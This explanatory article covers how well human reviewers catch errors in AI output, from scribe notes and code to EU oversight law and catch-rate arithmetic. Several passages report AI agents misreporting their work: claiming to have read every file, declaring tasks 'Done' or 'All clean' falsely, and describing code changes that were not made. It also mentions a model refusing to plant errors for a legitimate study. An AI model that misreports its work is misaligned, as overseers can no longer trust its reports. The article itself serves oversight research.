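# Human review of AI output: how well it catches errors and where it fails

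## What is human review of AI output, and what should it catch?

In human review of AI output, a person examines what an AI system has produced before it takes effect, then accepts, corrects or rejects it. Software developers do this with code, clinicians with medical notes, and lawyers with court filings. Their institutions rely on them to notice where the output departs from the request, its source material or the facts.

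Many clinicians, for example, now use an ambient scribe, a program that drafts the medical note from the conversation with a patient. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) describes the steps. A microphone picks up the conversation, speech recognition turns it into a transcript, and a language model turns the transcript into a draft in the required format. The clinician then checks, edits and signs the draft. Each stage works only from the previous stage's output, so a word the microphone misses is missing from every later stage.

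In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. In one consultation, held by telephone, the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not. The draft note still included a physical-examination section, which recorded the patient's description of a rash as something the clinician had seen.

In a clinic, that draft would next appear on the clinician's screen for signature. The clinician was on the call, so they are in a good position to catch the error, but only if they read that section and ask whether the examination it describes happened. If they sign without noticing the error, they are responsible for it, and the next doctor to open the record will take the examination as fact. Fox and colleagues replayed recorded and scripted consultations, so this note never entered a real patient's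 record. Of the 565 notes they collected, 31.3% contained at least one error that survived their checks.

### What an output can depart from

An output is unfaithful when it departs from the instruction, its source material, the facts, or what the system actually did. A reviewer needs different information to check for each kind of departure.

The easiest errors to picture are departures from the instructions. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2024), a study of errors in AI-generated code, gives the example of a program that must return "SUCCESS" but returns "OK". AI scribes also receive instructions, mostly about format, and Kuhn cites a comparison of six products in which mistakes in the standard four-part structure of a medical note were among the common errors. Output can also fail to meet requirements that the instructions don't state. In *LLM Hallucinations in Practical Code Generation*,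 Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) counted insecure file loading as an error, although the task description had not mentioned security.

For a medical note, the source material is the conversation. In one of the replayed consultations, the clinician specified up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but the draft note listed 500 mg up to four times daily, which is half the maximum dose. For code, the source is often the existing project. Zhang and colleagues show a model calling `generate_default_schema()` in a project that had no such function, only one with a similar, longer name.

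AI output can contradict facts that hold outside any one conversation or project. Another model in the same study passed a "year" setting to a standard Python function that has never had one. In text, the best-known example is the invented court case. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a study of New York's court rules on AI, mentions *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a court sanctioned lawyers for citing cases that did not exist.

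The system's own actions matter most with agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps by running commands and editing files. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, describe an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". It had uploaded the work to the wrong place, and the proposal the user wanted updated had not changed. Agents also misreport their work on text. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents to turn a software team's backlog into a planning brief and to vet a collection of mathematical proofs. In 22 of 40 runs on these two tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro falsely claimed to have read every file.

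Much of the literature calls some of the errors a reviewer should catch "hallucinations". In *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs*, Gao, Fan and colleagues (2025) define a hallucination as output that looks plausible and is well formed but is factually wrong, does not run, or does not match what the user intended. They try to distinguish hallucinations from ordinary mistakes by saying that only hallucinations are confident and unfounded, but they concede that the two are hard to tell apart, and a reviewer has to catch both. The word fits less well when a system gives a false account of its own actions. Smyth and colleagues point out that researchers judge a hallucination against the input or knowledge of the world, whereas the evidence against a false claim of work done is in the agent's own log.

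### Commission, omission and misreport

An error of commission is something wrong that is present in the output, such as the rash examination or an invented citation. To catch one, a reviewer usually needs to compare the output with the source or a reliable reference, though sometimes common sense is enough. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* reports that an AI scribe turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into *plantenzorg*, Dutch for "plant care". Common sense would not catch the halved paracetamol dose, because 500 mg four times a day is an ordinary instruction. The reviewer would need the transcript or a good memory of the consultation to see that it was wrong. Even the transcript can mislead a hurried reader. In another consultation, the clinician proposed a thumb splint and then immediately chose a wrist brace instead, but one scribe's note listed the splint as fitted. A reviewer who searched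 the transcript for the splint would have found it and might have missed the correction.

An error of omission is the absence of something the output should contain. In one consultation, the clinician told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, but the draft included only the resulting advice and not the diagnosis. In code, a typical omission is a situation the program fails to handle. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) reports that practitioners consider such omissions hard to diagnose.

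To notice an omission, a reviewer needs some independent idea of what should be there. Williams argues that reviewing a legal brief cannot suffice "even in principle" to catch a missing controlling precedent, because nothing in the brief points to it and the only way to find it is to redo the research. That seems right where the possible sources are as open-ended as a state's case law, but it is too strong where the source is short and complete. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) make the same observation about omissions in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, but partly get around the problem by listing the facts in the transcript and then looking for each one in the note. They built the method for AI reviewers, but a person with a checklist could do the same.

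A misreport is an AI system's false or incomplete account of its own work. To catch one, a reviewer needs a record of the commands the system ran, the results that came back, and the files it changed. Yang and colleagues stress that an agent can report an unfinished task accurately and describe a successful one falsely. In one of their cases, an agent ran a code checker and announced "All clean", but it had filtered the checker's output down to a line giving the number of files checked, 236. That line showed only that the check had run, and a later run found an error.

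Agents often misreport their work. Yang and colleagues compared 435 work reports with the agents' logs and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. Smyth and colleagues ran twelve models on file-review tasks and counted a file as opened if even one line of it had reached the model. Even by that generous standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In about half of those incomplete runs, the agent said it had covered everything, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. Such omissions are harder to spot from the report alone than false statements are.

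The split between errors of commission and omission depends heavily on who counts them. Omissions made up 23% of the verified errors in *One note in three*, compared with 54% to 86% in the earlier audits it uses for comparison. Fox and colleagues traced much of the variation in such counts to the instruction given to whoever judges a suspected error. When the same AI model judged the same notes, it confirmed 9.3% of the suspected errors under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one.

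### What reviewers do in practice

Most code review happens on a pull request, a proposed change to a program submitted for review before anyone merges it into the main code. It consists of a written description and a "diff", which shows line by line what the change adds and removes. The reviewer reads the description to learn what the change is for, reads the diff to see whether the code does that, looks at the results of any automated tests, and then approves the change, asks for corrections or rejects it.

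A coding agent usually also writes the description that reviewers use to understand its change. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, scored 23,247 pull requests by five agents and found a serious mismatch between description and code in 1.7%. The true share is probably higher, since their automatic score missed nearly half of the mismatches in a hand-labelled sample. Among the mismatched descriptions they sorted by type, the most common fault was claiming changes that were not in the code. Project maintainers accepted 28.3% of the badly mismatched pull requests and 80.0% of the rest. Some of the mismatched ones were empty or visibly unfinished, and a maintainer would have rejected those anyway, so the lower acceptance rate doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers caught the false descriptions. Gong and colleagues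 advise reviewers to check first that the diff is not empty.

Some developers no longer read the diff. They give an agent a task, come back later to a summary, and decide from it what to accept and what to look into. They are reviewing the agent's report of its work, which is why misreports matter so much in software.

With text, review mostly means editing a draft. Kuhn advises clinicians to compare the draft with their memory of the consultation, check that the key information is present and attributed to the right speaker, check that corrected statements appear in their final version, and delete anything the conversation does not support. Lawyers also have to check citations by looking up each case in a legal database to confirm that it exists and supports the point. Since June 2026, New York judges have been able to adopt a model rule that requires anyone filing an AI-assisted document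 to "carefully review" it and independently ensure that it contains no fabricated cases or statutes.

Both kinds of work end in a signature or an approval. Under the New York rule, the signature certifies that the review took place. As Williams notes, it makes the signer responsible for whatever the tool produced, but it is not evidence that the review was good.

A reviewer must also be able to stop or change the output. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, distinguishes detecting a problem from intervening, which requires authority, skill and time. Someone who reads a note after it has entered the patient's record may well find an error, but that is not review in the sense used here.

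### Testing and monitoring

Review checks one particular output before it takes effect, whereas testing before release measures how often the system fails on prepared cases. Fox and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they replayed the same consultations through three scribes, although the products were already on the market. A hospital can learn from such a test that about one note in three contains an error, but not whether a particular note does. The distinction is a little less clear in software, where automated tests often run on each pull request. These tests check an individual change, but no person does the checking, and the reviewer considers their results along with everything else.

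Monitoring means looking for patterns once a system is in use, usually by checking a sample. In the pilot behind *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts for wrongly included material, omissions, hallucinations and bias. The pilot also tracked how much of the drafted text the physicians changed. Monitoring does not replace review, and people who monitor a system often assume that review is also happening. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians audited random notes of their own and considered the scribe safe as long as someone examined every note before submission.

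### Catch rate and false-alarm rate

The catch rate is the share of faulty outputs, or of individual errors, that a reviewer detects. The two measures can differ widely. A clinician who finds one of three errors in a draft has detected a faulty draft but only a third of its errors. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that the reviewer wrongly flags.

Researchers can't measure the catch rate from ordinary work, because nobody knows how many errors reviewers missed. They therefore run planted-error studies, in which they put errors into otherwise sound material, record where each one is, give the material to reviewers and count how many they find. Good planted errors are hard to make. For *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox and colleagues tried 126 times to remove every trace of a fact from a medical note, and only 71 attempts passed their checks. Most of the others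 failed because the fact survived elsewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally. For *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), who design tests of how well people work with AI, first asked a model to put a falsehood into its own draft. The model refused, and sometimes gave the planted error away by explaining why. The researchers now use code to insert the errors after the model has replied.

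A catch rate means little without the false-alarm rate beside it. Suppose that three reviewers each receive 100 drafts, of which 30 are faulty.

| Reviewer | Faulty drafts flagged (of 30) | Sound drafts flagged (of 70) | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 24 | 7 | 80% | 10% |
| Suspicious | 24 | 42 | 80% | 60% |
| Flags everything | 30 | 70 | 100% | 100% |

On catch rate alone, the reviewer who flags everything comes first, without having read a word. The careful and the suspicious reviewer look identical, yet 24 of the careful reviewer's 31 flags point to a real fault, against 24 of the suspicious reviewer's 66. Peh and colleagues combine the two rates using signal detection theory, a standard way of measuring how well someone tells a signal from noise. With H for the catch rate and FA for the false-alarm rate, sensitivity is

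d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(FA),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a distance, in standard deviations, from the middle of a bell curve. The careful reviewer scores about 2.1 and the suspicious one about 0.6. Someone who flags drafts at random scores zero, however many they flag.

Fox and colleagues asked two clinicians to judge samples of the errors from *One note in three*, mixed with suspected errors that the AI checkers had thrown out. One clinician judged 29 of 30 items to be genuine errors, and the other judged 16 of 16. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that this could equally mean that nearly all the items were real errors or that clinicians who are asked to confirm an error tend to say yes. Peh and colleagues guard against this bias in their own tests by placing true but surprising statements next to the planted errors, so that a candidate who objects to everything loses marks.

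How readily a reviewer should flag something depends on how common errors are and on how much harm comes from missing an error or querying a correct entry. One scribe recorded a definite aspirin allergy for a patient with chest pain whose answer to the allergy question was inaudible. Asking the patient again takes a few seconds, while leaving the entry in place could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack, so it makes sense to query such entries even if most turn out to be correct.

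## Why is review relied on to catch what AI gets wrong?

Institutions rely on review partly because fewer people handle a piece of work when AI produces it. A program or a legal brief used to pass through several people, any of whom might notice that it no longer matched the request. When an AI system does most of that work, the person who checks the result may be the only one left who can notice. Professional rules and laws add to that person's responsibility by requiring someone to answer for the output, however it was produced.

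### Translation, mediators and intermediaries

Actor-network theory, an approach to sociology that developed in France in the 1980s, is one way to describe that path. In this theory, work passes along a chain of people and things, and a thing counts as an actor if it affects what happens. A speed bump is an actor, for example, because it slows traffic much as a police officer would.

Callon (1986), in *Some elements of a sociology of translation*, followed three marine researchers who wanted to restore the dwindling scallop population of St Brieuc Bay in Brittany. In Japan they had seen scallop larvae anchor themselves to collectors in the sea and grow there, safe from predators. Nobody knew whether the French species would do the same. The researchers set out nets, and about a hundred larvae settled on them. They counted the larvae, turned the counts into tables and curves, and presented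 these to colleagues in Brest in 1974. The local fishermen were represented there in a similar way, since they had voted for delegates and the researchers reported the delegates' views. By the end, the three researchers were speaking for the scallops, the fishermen and the scientists who studied scallops.

Callon calls this translation. To translate, in this sense, is to move something into another place or form, and also to put what others want into one's own words and so become their spokesman. The steps are useful because the scallops themselves can't be brought into a conference room, but the result may not hold. Callon quotes the Italian pun *traduttore, traditore* (the translator is a traitor). In the following years the collectors stayed empty, and one Christmas Eve the fishermen dredged up the protected scallops that their delegates had agreed to leave alone.

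The distinction that matters most for review is the one Latour (2005) drew in *Reassembling the Social* between intermediaries and mediators. An intermediary passes something on unchanged, so its output can be predicted from its input, whereas a mediator changes what it carries, which makes its input a poor guide to its output. A computer that works properly is an intermediary, but it can become a mediator when it breaks down. In Latour's view, most links in a chain are mediators, and intermediaries are rare and take extra work to produce.

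After decades of testing, developers trust compilers, the programs that turn their code into instructions a processor can run. A compiler rewrites everything it receives, but developers trust it to preserve the meaning, and hardly anyone reads its output. Language models that write code from a request in English haven't earned that trust. The request leaves most of the details open, and two runs of the same request can produce different programs. The scribe that halved a paracetamol dose also changed what it was given, although a clinic that buys a scribe wants the meaning passed on unchanged. The next doctor can treat the note as a faithful record because the clinician has checked the draft against the consultation.

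### From several readers to one

In the older way of building software, a designer typically planned a feature, an analyst wrote a specification for it, a developer built it, and a tester checked it. Suppose a clinic wants to let patients cancel appointments online until the day before. Developers need a precise rule, so the analyst writes "up to 24 hours before the start" in the specification. The developer codes that rule, the tester writes tests from the specification, and the code passes. A patient with a 3 p.m. appointment on Tuesday who tries to cancel at 5 p.m. on Monday gets an error message.

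The chain introduced this mistake, but several people in it also had a chance to notice it. The developer might have asked whether "the day before" really meant 24 hours, perhaps because an earlier project had drawn complaints about the same rule. A tester who imagined being a patient might have tried Monday afternoon. The designer might have spotted the problem at a demonstration. Any of them could have missed it, and a tester who worked strictly from the specification would have accepted the error as correct.

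Now suppose the designer types the same request into a coding agent. The agent reads "until the day before" as 24 hours, writes the code, writes and runs tests that check for 24 hours, and reports that patients can now cancel until the day before. The tests pass because they are based on the same misreading as the code, and the report repeats the designer's words. The reviewer, whether that is the designer or a colleague who reads the pull request, is then the only person who can compare the result with what the clinic wanted.

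Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, makes a similar argument about the judgment that developers build into AI models. In most institutions, a serious decision passes through several people, so one can catch another's mistake. A model merges much of that judgment into a single set of weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A flaw in the weights therefore reaches everywhere people use the model, unless a later check catches it. Extra copies of the model don't protect against this because they share the flaw, a problem engineers call common-mode failure. Singhal compares the model's position to Callon's "obligatory passage point", a place that everyone has to go through to get what they want.

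*Bruno Latour — On AI*, a 2026 text from the Orange Pill Cycle, applies the theory to AI-assisted software work and describes the change as a collapse of translation chains. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, generated it in imitation of Latour, who died in 2022 and neither wrote nor endorsed it, so it is no guide to what he thought. Venturini (2023), who knew Latour, had tried a similar exercise with ChatGPT and found the result passable in style but "quite shallow in meaning". The Claude text helpfully points out that taking a developer out of the chain removes delays and misunderstandings, but also whatever the developer knew that the specification left out. This point does not depend on Latour's authority, but the text's evidence is thin and comes mostly from the experience of one entrepreneur, Edo Segal, whose team built a product with Claude in thirty days.

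There are several objections to the compression argument. Fewer handovers mean fewer chances to miscommunicate a request, and the mistake in the clinic example happened at a handover. A designer who works directly with an agent can try the feature within minutes, see the error message and ask for a change. The Orange Pill Cycle text concedes that the older chains were often slow and wasteful. Many programs never had such a chain, because one developer designed, wrote and tested them. Neither Singhal nor the Claude text counts the errors that the older arrangement caught or introduced, so the size of the loss is unknown.

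A doctor who wrote up a consultation from memory was the only link between the conversation and the record. An AI scribe adds several steps in between. The doctor is still the only person in the chain, but now checks the note instead of writing it. In both medicine and software, more of the translation now happens without anyone who understands the request looking at it, and that matters more than the length of the chain.

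Other checks also remain besides review. Compilers reject some faulty code, tests written independently of the agent can expose a misreading, and users complain. These checks are weakest when a result looks plausible but departs from an intention nobody wrote down, as with the cancellation rule, and human review matters most there. Yet human review has shrunk in some places. The Claude text describes code review going from weeks to minutes, and some teams have dropped human review altogether.

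### What counts as a failure?

Actor-network theory helps to explain why output changes on its way to the user, but not which changes are errors. In the theory's terms, an AI scribe translates the consultation whether it leaves out the small talk or the diagnosis, but only leaving out the diagnosis is an error.

Callon avoids this judgment on principle. He refuses to call the researchers' belief in anchorage an illusion or a mistake, and he treats whether a spokesman truly represents others as a practical question, answered by whether the scallops settle on the nets. This is a sound way to study a scientific controversy but of little use to a reviewer, who has to decide before the consequences arrive. For example, the practical test of the aspirin allergy that one scribe invented might come when the patient needs aspirin during a heart attack.

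Latour (1999), in *On recalling ANT*, described actor-network theory as more a method for following what people and things do than an alternative theory of society. In a dialogue in his 2005 book, a professor tells a student who complains that the theory is hard to apply to a case study of organisations that it "isn't applicable to anything."

Latour's account of science comes closer to offering a standard. Venturini explains that he saw the scientific method as a reversible chain of transformations, in which each element stands for the one before it. A sceptical colleague in Brest could in principle have traced the curve back to the table, the table to the count, and the count to the larvae on the net. Venturini doubts that generative AI meets this standard, because its recent success came from giving up transparency for results.

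An organisation can restore some of that reversibility even if the model itself stays opaque. If it keeps the transcript with the note and the command log with the agent's report, a reviewer can trace a sentence back to its source. A traceable output can still be wrong, though. A complete log of the agent's work on the cancellation page would show exactly how "the day before" became 24 hours, but not that the clinic minded. To call the result a failure, the reviewer needs a standard from outside the log, in this case what the clinic wanted.

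Review adds another person who can distort information while passing it on. A clinician who corrects an AI draft from memory can add something that nobody said. A developer who approves a change has usually found nothing wrong in the time available, but colleagues who later rely on the approval may take it to mean that the code is correct. Review therefore helps only if the reviewer can check the output against something other than the AI's own account.

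Callon writes that "to speak for others is to first silence those in whose name we speak". Similarly, a reviewer who reads only an agent's summary gets the agent's account of the code without seeing the code itself. Segal's experience shows how much review depends on knowledge from outside the text. According to the Orange Pill Cycle text, Claude gave him an elegant passage that relied on "smooth space", a concept of the philosopher Gilles Deleuze. He read it twice, liked it and moved on. The next morning he had a doubt, checked, and found that Deleuze had meant something quite different. A reader who knew nothing of Deleuze would have had no reason to check.

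### Someone has to answer for the output

Even if software could find every error, people would still want to know who is accountable for the result. An AI system cannot lose a licence or pay damages. Singhal follows Latour in treating an action as the work of a whole network, but holds that only the people and institutions in that network can be accountable, each according to what they knew and could have changed.

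Timaite and Castelle argue in *Agents without Agency* that actor-network theory neglects power and accountability, and that calling machines agents can draw attention away from the companies that build and sell them. This criticism has some force, because the theory describes a net and a researcher in the same terms. It doesn't undermine the observation that AI systems change what they pass on, since an object can alter a message without being to blame for the change.

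Professionals took responsibility for work prepared by others long before AI. Doctors sign notes that assistants have typed, and lawyers sign briefs that junior colleagues have researched. Patients, clients and judges know from the signature whom to hold responsible. AI has largely taken the assistant's place. In 2024 the American Bar Association's ethics committee advised that a lawyer who relies on AI output without an appropriate degree of independent verification could breach the duty of competence. New York's model court rule sets a similar expectation by requiring a certificate of careful review with each filing. Most software developers don't need a licence, so responsibility for a merged change depends on employment contracts and each project's customs.

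Accountability also limits how much of the checking people can hand to another machine. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, a study of how institutions might handle a large volume of AI-written submissions, points out that a person who approves a document because an unverified AI checker passed it has certified something that nobody reviewed. The checker may well have been right, but signing the document still implies that a person checked it.

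### What European law requires

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under *Article 14*, developers must design these systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and it must be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use.

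Article 14 also requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand what it can and cannot do, watch for anomalies, and "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, which the article calls automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system. The Act requires a second reader, of the kind the compressed chain has lost, only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can waive this for policing and border control.

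None of this applies yet. In 2026 the European Union amended the Act, postponing the rules for high-risk systems but leaving the wording of Article 14 unchanged. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. The amendment also allows the European Commission to limit the requirement for some of those products where other EU law already gives equal or better protection.

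One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service last updated in October 2026. A developer who follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers. The European standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026. The others are still in preparation.

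A tool doesn't become high-risk just because it drafts code or helps a lawyer write a brief. Much of the everyday review of AI output will therefore still depend on professional duties, contracts and habit, even after Article 14 takes effect.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, is narrower but has applied since 25 May 2018. As adopted in 2016, it gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes this necessary, the law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, the person can insist that a human intervene, give their own view and contest the decision.

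Human intervention under Article 22 of the GDPR may come only after the decision, and only if the person asks, so the article doesn't guarantee that anyone reviews a decision before it takes effect. The AI Act leaves the GDPR's protections in place, but the Commission separately proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025.

### Blame without detection

The main objection to all these rules is that they assign blame for errors without making anyone more likely to find them. The best-known term for this worry is the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish's "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Singhal's summary of Elish's idea, a human operator with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation. A clinician with forty drafts to sign at the end of a shift risks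 being blamed in this way.

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, took the objection further in 2022. He surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and argued that, on the available evidence, people cannot provide the required oversight. He thinks such policies can do harm because they reassure officials about faulty tools and help agencies and vendors escape responsibility.

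Naito calls human review a "load-bearing" premise of AI governance because Article 14, the risk framework of the US standards agency NIST and many deployment guidelines all rest on the assumption that reviewers can scrutinise what they approve. Doubts about that assumption are older than generative AI. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that automation leaves people to watch a system that usually works and step in when it fails in an unfamiliar way, which is the work they are least suited to.

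A defender of the rules can reply that blame helps people find errors, because someone who will be held responsible for a mistake has a reason to look for it, to ask for more time, or to stop using a tool that makes too many. The better rules also place duties on others besides the individual reviewer. Article 14 puts its main duty on the developer, and the Act separately requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to exercise it. An employer who gives one clerk a thousand decisions a day to approve would struggle to meet that standard, even if the clerk signed every one.

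European privacy regulators advise that a token gesture does not count as human involvement under Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts solely automated decisions. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score that a lender relies on heavily, even if the lender makes the final decision. Having a nominal human at the end of the process may therefore not exempt a decision from Article 22.

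This reply works best where the person blamed can change the conditions of the work. A junior lawyer can look up every citation but can't move the deadline, and a clinician can't redesign the AI scribe. Singhal adds that developers can also blame the machine by saying that a model "went rogue", which draws attention away from the people who trained and deployed it. A sensible answer to both dangers is to divide responsibility among everyone involved, in proportion to what each party knew and could have prevented.

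Liability is also weak because it depends on somebody eventually discovering the error. An invented court case is easy to expose once an opponent looks it up, but a diagnosis missing from a medical note may never be noticed, so the threat of blame does little to make anyone search for it. As Naito notes, institutions respond only to the errors they observe.

Green proposes that before a public agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to produce evidence that the planned oversight works and submit its case to public review. Article 14 requires effective oversight but doesn't specify a catch rate. Under the 2026 amendment, organisations must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. To gather the evidence Green calls for, a hospital could run a planted-error study with its own clinicians.

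## How much protection can a review step give in principle?

A hospital that ran a planted-error study with its own clinicians would learn their catch rate and false-alarm rate. To predict how many faulty notes would still reach patients' records, it would also need to know how many drafts are faulty.

### Review as a filter

Suppose that a share p of an AI system's drafts are faulty. A reviewer flags a share h of the faulty drafts (the catch rate) and a share f of the sound ones (the false-alarm rate), withdraws every flagged draft and accepts the rest. The residual error rate, which is the share of accepted drafts that are still faulty, is then

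p(1 − h) / [p(1 − h) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

The top line counts the faulty drafts that the reviewer accepted, and the bottom line counts everything the reviewer accepted. In the same way, the share of flags that point to a real fault is

ph / [ph + (1 − p)f].

Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 drafts, of which 10% are faulty. The reviewer catches 33% of the faulty drafts (an assumed rate) and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. That means the reviewer flags 33 faulty drafts and 45 sound ones. Of the 922 drafts accepted, 67, or 7.3%, are faulty. Of the 78 drafts flagged, 42% are faulty.

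This reviewer lowers the error rate from 10% to 7.3%. To lower it to 1% with the same false-alarm rate, the reviewer would have to catch 91% of the faulty drafts. A reviewer whose catch rate only equals the false-alarm rate is flagging at random, so the accepted drafts are faulty as often as the original ones.

*Auditing the Judge* (2026), a paper on checking the reasoning of language models, gives another formula for the residual error rate, p(1 − h) / (1 − b), where b is the share of drafts flagged. This version makes the benefit of a better reviewer easier to see. If the share flagged stays the same, raising the catch rate by ten percentage points lowers the residual error rate ten times as much when 10% of drafts are faulty as when 1% are.

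In practice, reviewers usually correct a faulty draft instead of withdrawing it, and the correction can fail. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of checks on US food-assistance payments, models detection and correction separately. In its main scenario, AI flags 80% of the errors of the types it can detect and human reviewers correct 80% of those flagged, so 64% of the detectable errors get fixed. The AI cannot detect some other types of error at all. If the reviewer of the 1,000 drafts also corrected 80% of the faults found, about 74 faulty drafts would go out instead of 67.

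### When errors are rare

If the AI improves so that only 1% of the drafts are faulty, a reviewer with the same catch rate and false-alarm rate finds about 3 of the 10 faulty drafts and wrongly flags about 50 sound ones. Only about 6% of the flags are then correct. The accepted drafts are much better, with only 0.7% still faulty, but most of that improvement came from the AI.

At 20 drafts a day, a reviewer who used to find a real error every day and a half now finds one about every three working weeks, with roughly one false alarm a day in between. This also gives the reviewer good reason to search less thoroughly or to stop mentioning small doubts.

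Psychologists who study visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage, distinguish between deciding that something is a target and giving up the search. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a model in which each decision has its own threshold. When targets are rare, people can miss a larger share of them.

Stopping a check early can be sensible. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search in which the chance of finding an existing error within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find it. The worker chooses V to minimize total time, including the time someone will later lose to any error that escapes. If an error takes 5 minutes to find on average, 10 minutes to repair and 600 minutes to deal with if it escapes, checking saves time only when more than about 0.85%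 of drafts are faulty.

With these numbers, when 10% of drafts are faulty, the best checking time is about 12 minutes per draft, which catches 92% of the errors. When 1% are faulty, the best time is about 50 seconds, which catches 15%. In both cases about 0.85% of all drafts go out with an error. A better AI therefore saves the worker time without making the final work more accurate, until it becomes so good that checking is no longer worth the time. The exact match depends on the assumed search curve, and Lijo finds that the error rate drifts under other curves. Still, the model exposes a weakness in the simple filter, which treats the catch rate as fixed when it may well fall as the AI improves.

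A reviewer who trusts the AI too much does worse. Someone who believes that 1% of drafts are faulty when the true figure is 10% would check for 50 seconds and let errors through in 8.5% of drafts. Lijo tested this prediction by having an AI model check business briefs against company filings. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, the model checked seven fewer of the nine figures in a brief than when it knew the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none. This isn't evidence about people, because the reviewer was a model with the costs written into its instructions.

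A team would also need to check many drafts before it could conclude that review is unnecessary. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%, it would need to audit 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors.

### Why "be careful" may not help

The filter has separate rates for catches and false alarms, but both depend on how suspicious a draft has to look before the reviewer flags it. Signal detection theory separates that threshold from the reviewer's ability to tell faulty drafts from sound ones. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes using this theory to study how well people oversee AI.

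Imagine that every draft gives the reviewer some degree of suspicion. Faulty drafts tend to arouse more of it, but the two groups overlap, because some errors look harmless and some correct statements look odd. Sensitivity, or d′, measures the distance between the groups. The threshold, which the theory calls the criterion, is the level of suspicion at which the reviewer objects. Peh and colleagues calculate it as

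c = −½[Φ⁻¹(h) + Φ⁻¹(f)],

where Φ⁻¹ is the same conversion as in the formula for d′. A high c means that the reviewer is reluctant to flag. The reviewer in the first example has a d′ of 1.2 and a c of about 1.0.

Suppose a manager now urges this reviewer to be careful, and the reviewer starts objecting on weaker suspicion. The table compares the effect of this change on the 1,000 drafts, 100 of them faulty, with the effect of a real gain in ability.

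| Reviewer | d′ | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Faulty drafts accepted | Sound drafts flagged | Flags that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 1.2 | 33% | 5% | 67 | 45 | 42% |
| More suspicious | 1.2 | 60% | 17% | 40 | 154 | 28% |
| Very suspicious | 1.2 | 80% | 36% | 20 | 322 | 20% |
| Better at telling the difference | 1.9 | 60% | 5% | 40 | 45 | 57% |

The more suspicious reviewer catches 27 more faulty drafts but wrongly flags 109 more sound ones, about four for each extra catch. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious each kind of mistake is.

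Research on fake news suggests that this worry applies in practice. Players of the online game Bad News learn the tricks of misinformation by spreading it themselves, and early evaluations found that they rated false headlines as less reliable after playing. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) summarises a later re-analysis, which found that in all but two experiments players had become more sceptical of news in general without getting better at telling true from false. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated one of the two exceptions with 150 Indian participants, this time varying which headlines came before and after the game, and found no improvement. A few other experiments found small gains, including one that added feedback exercises.

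Headlines are a limited guide to reviewing AI output, because players could judge only how plausible each one looked. A reviewer who responds to a warning by opening the source can get better at telling sound output from faulty output, because the source supplies new evidence. Scientific American describes a study in which Boston University researchers warned students that ChatGPT often summarises academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex maths. The warned students were significantly more likely to verify the summaries, but not the maths. Asking reviewers for a specific check therefore seems more promising than asking them to be careful, at least if they have time to do it.

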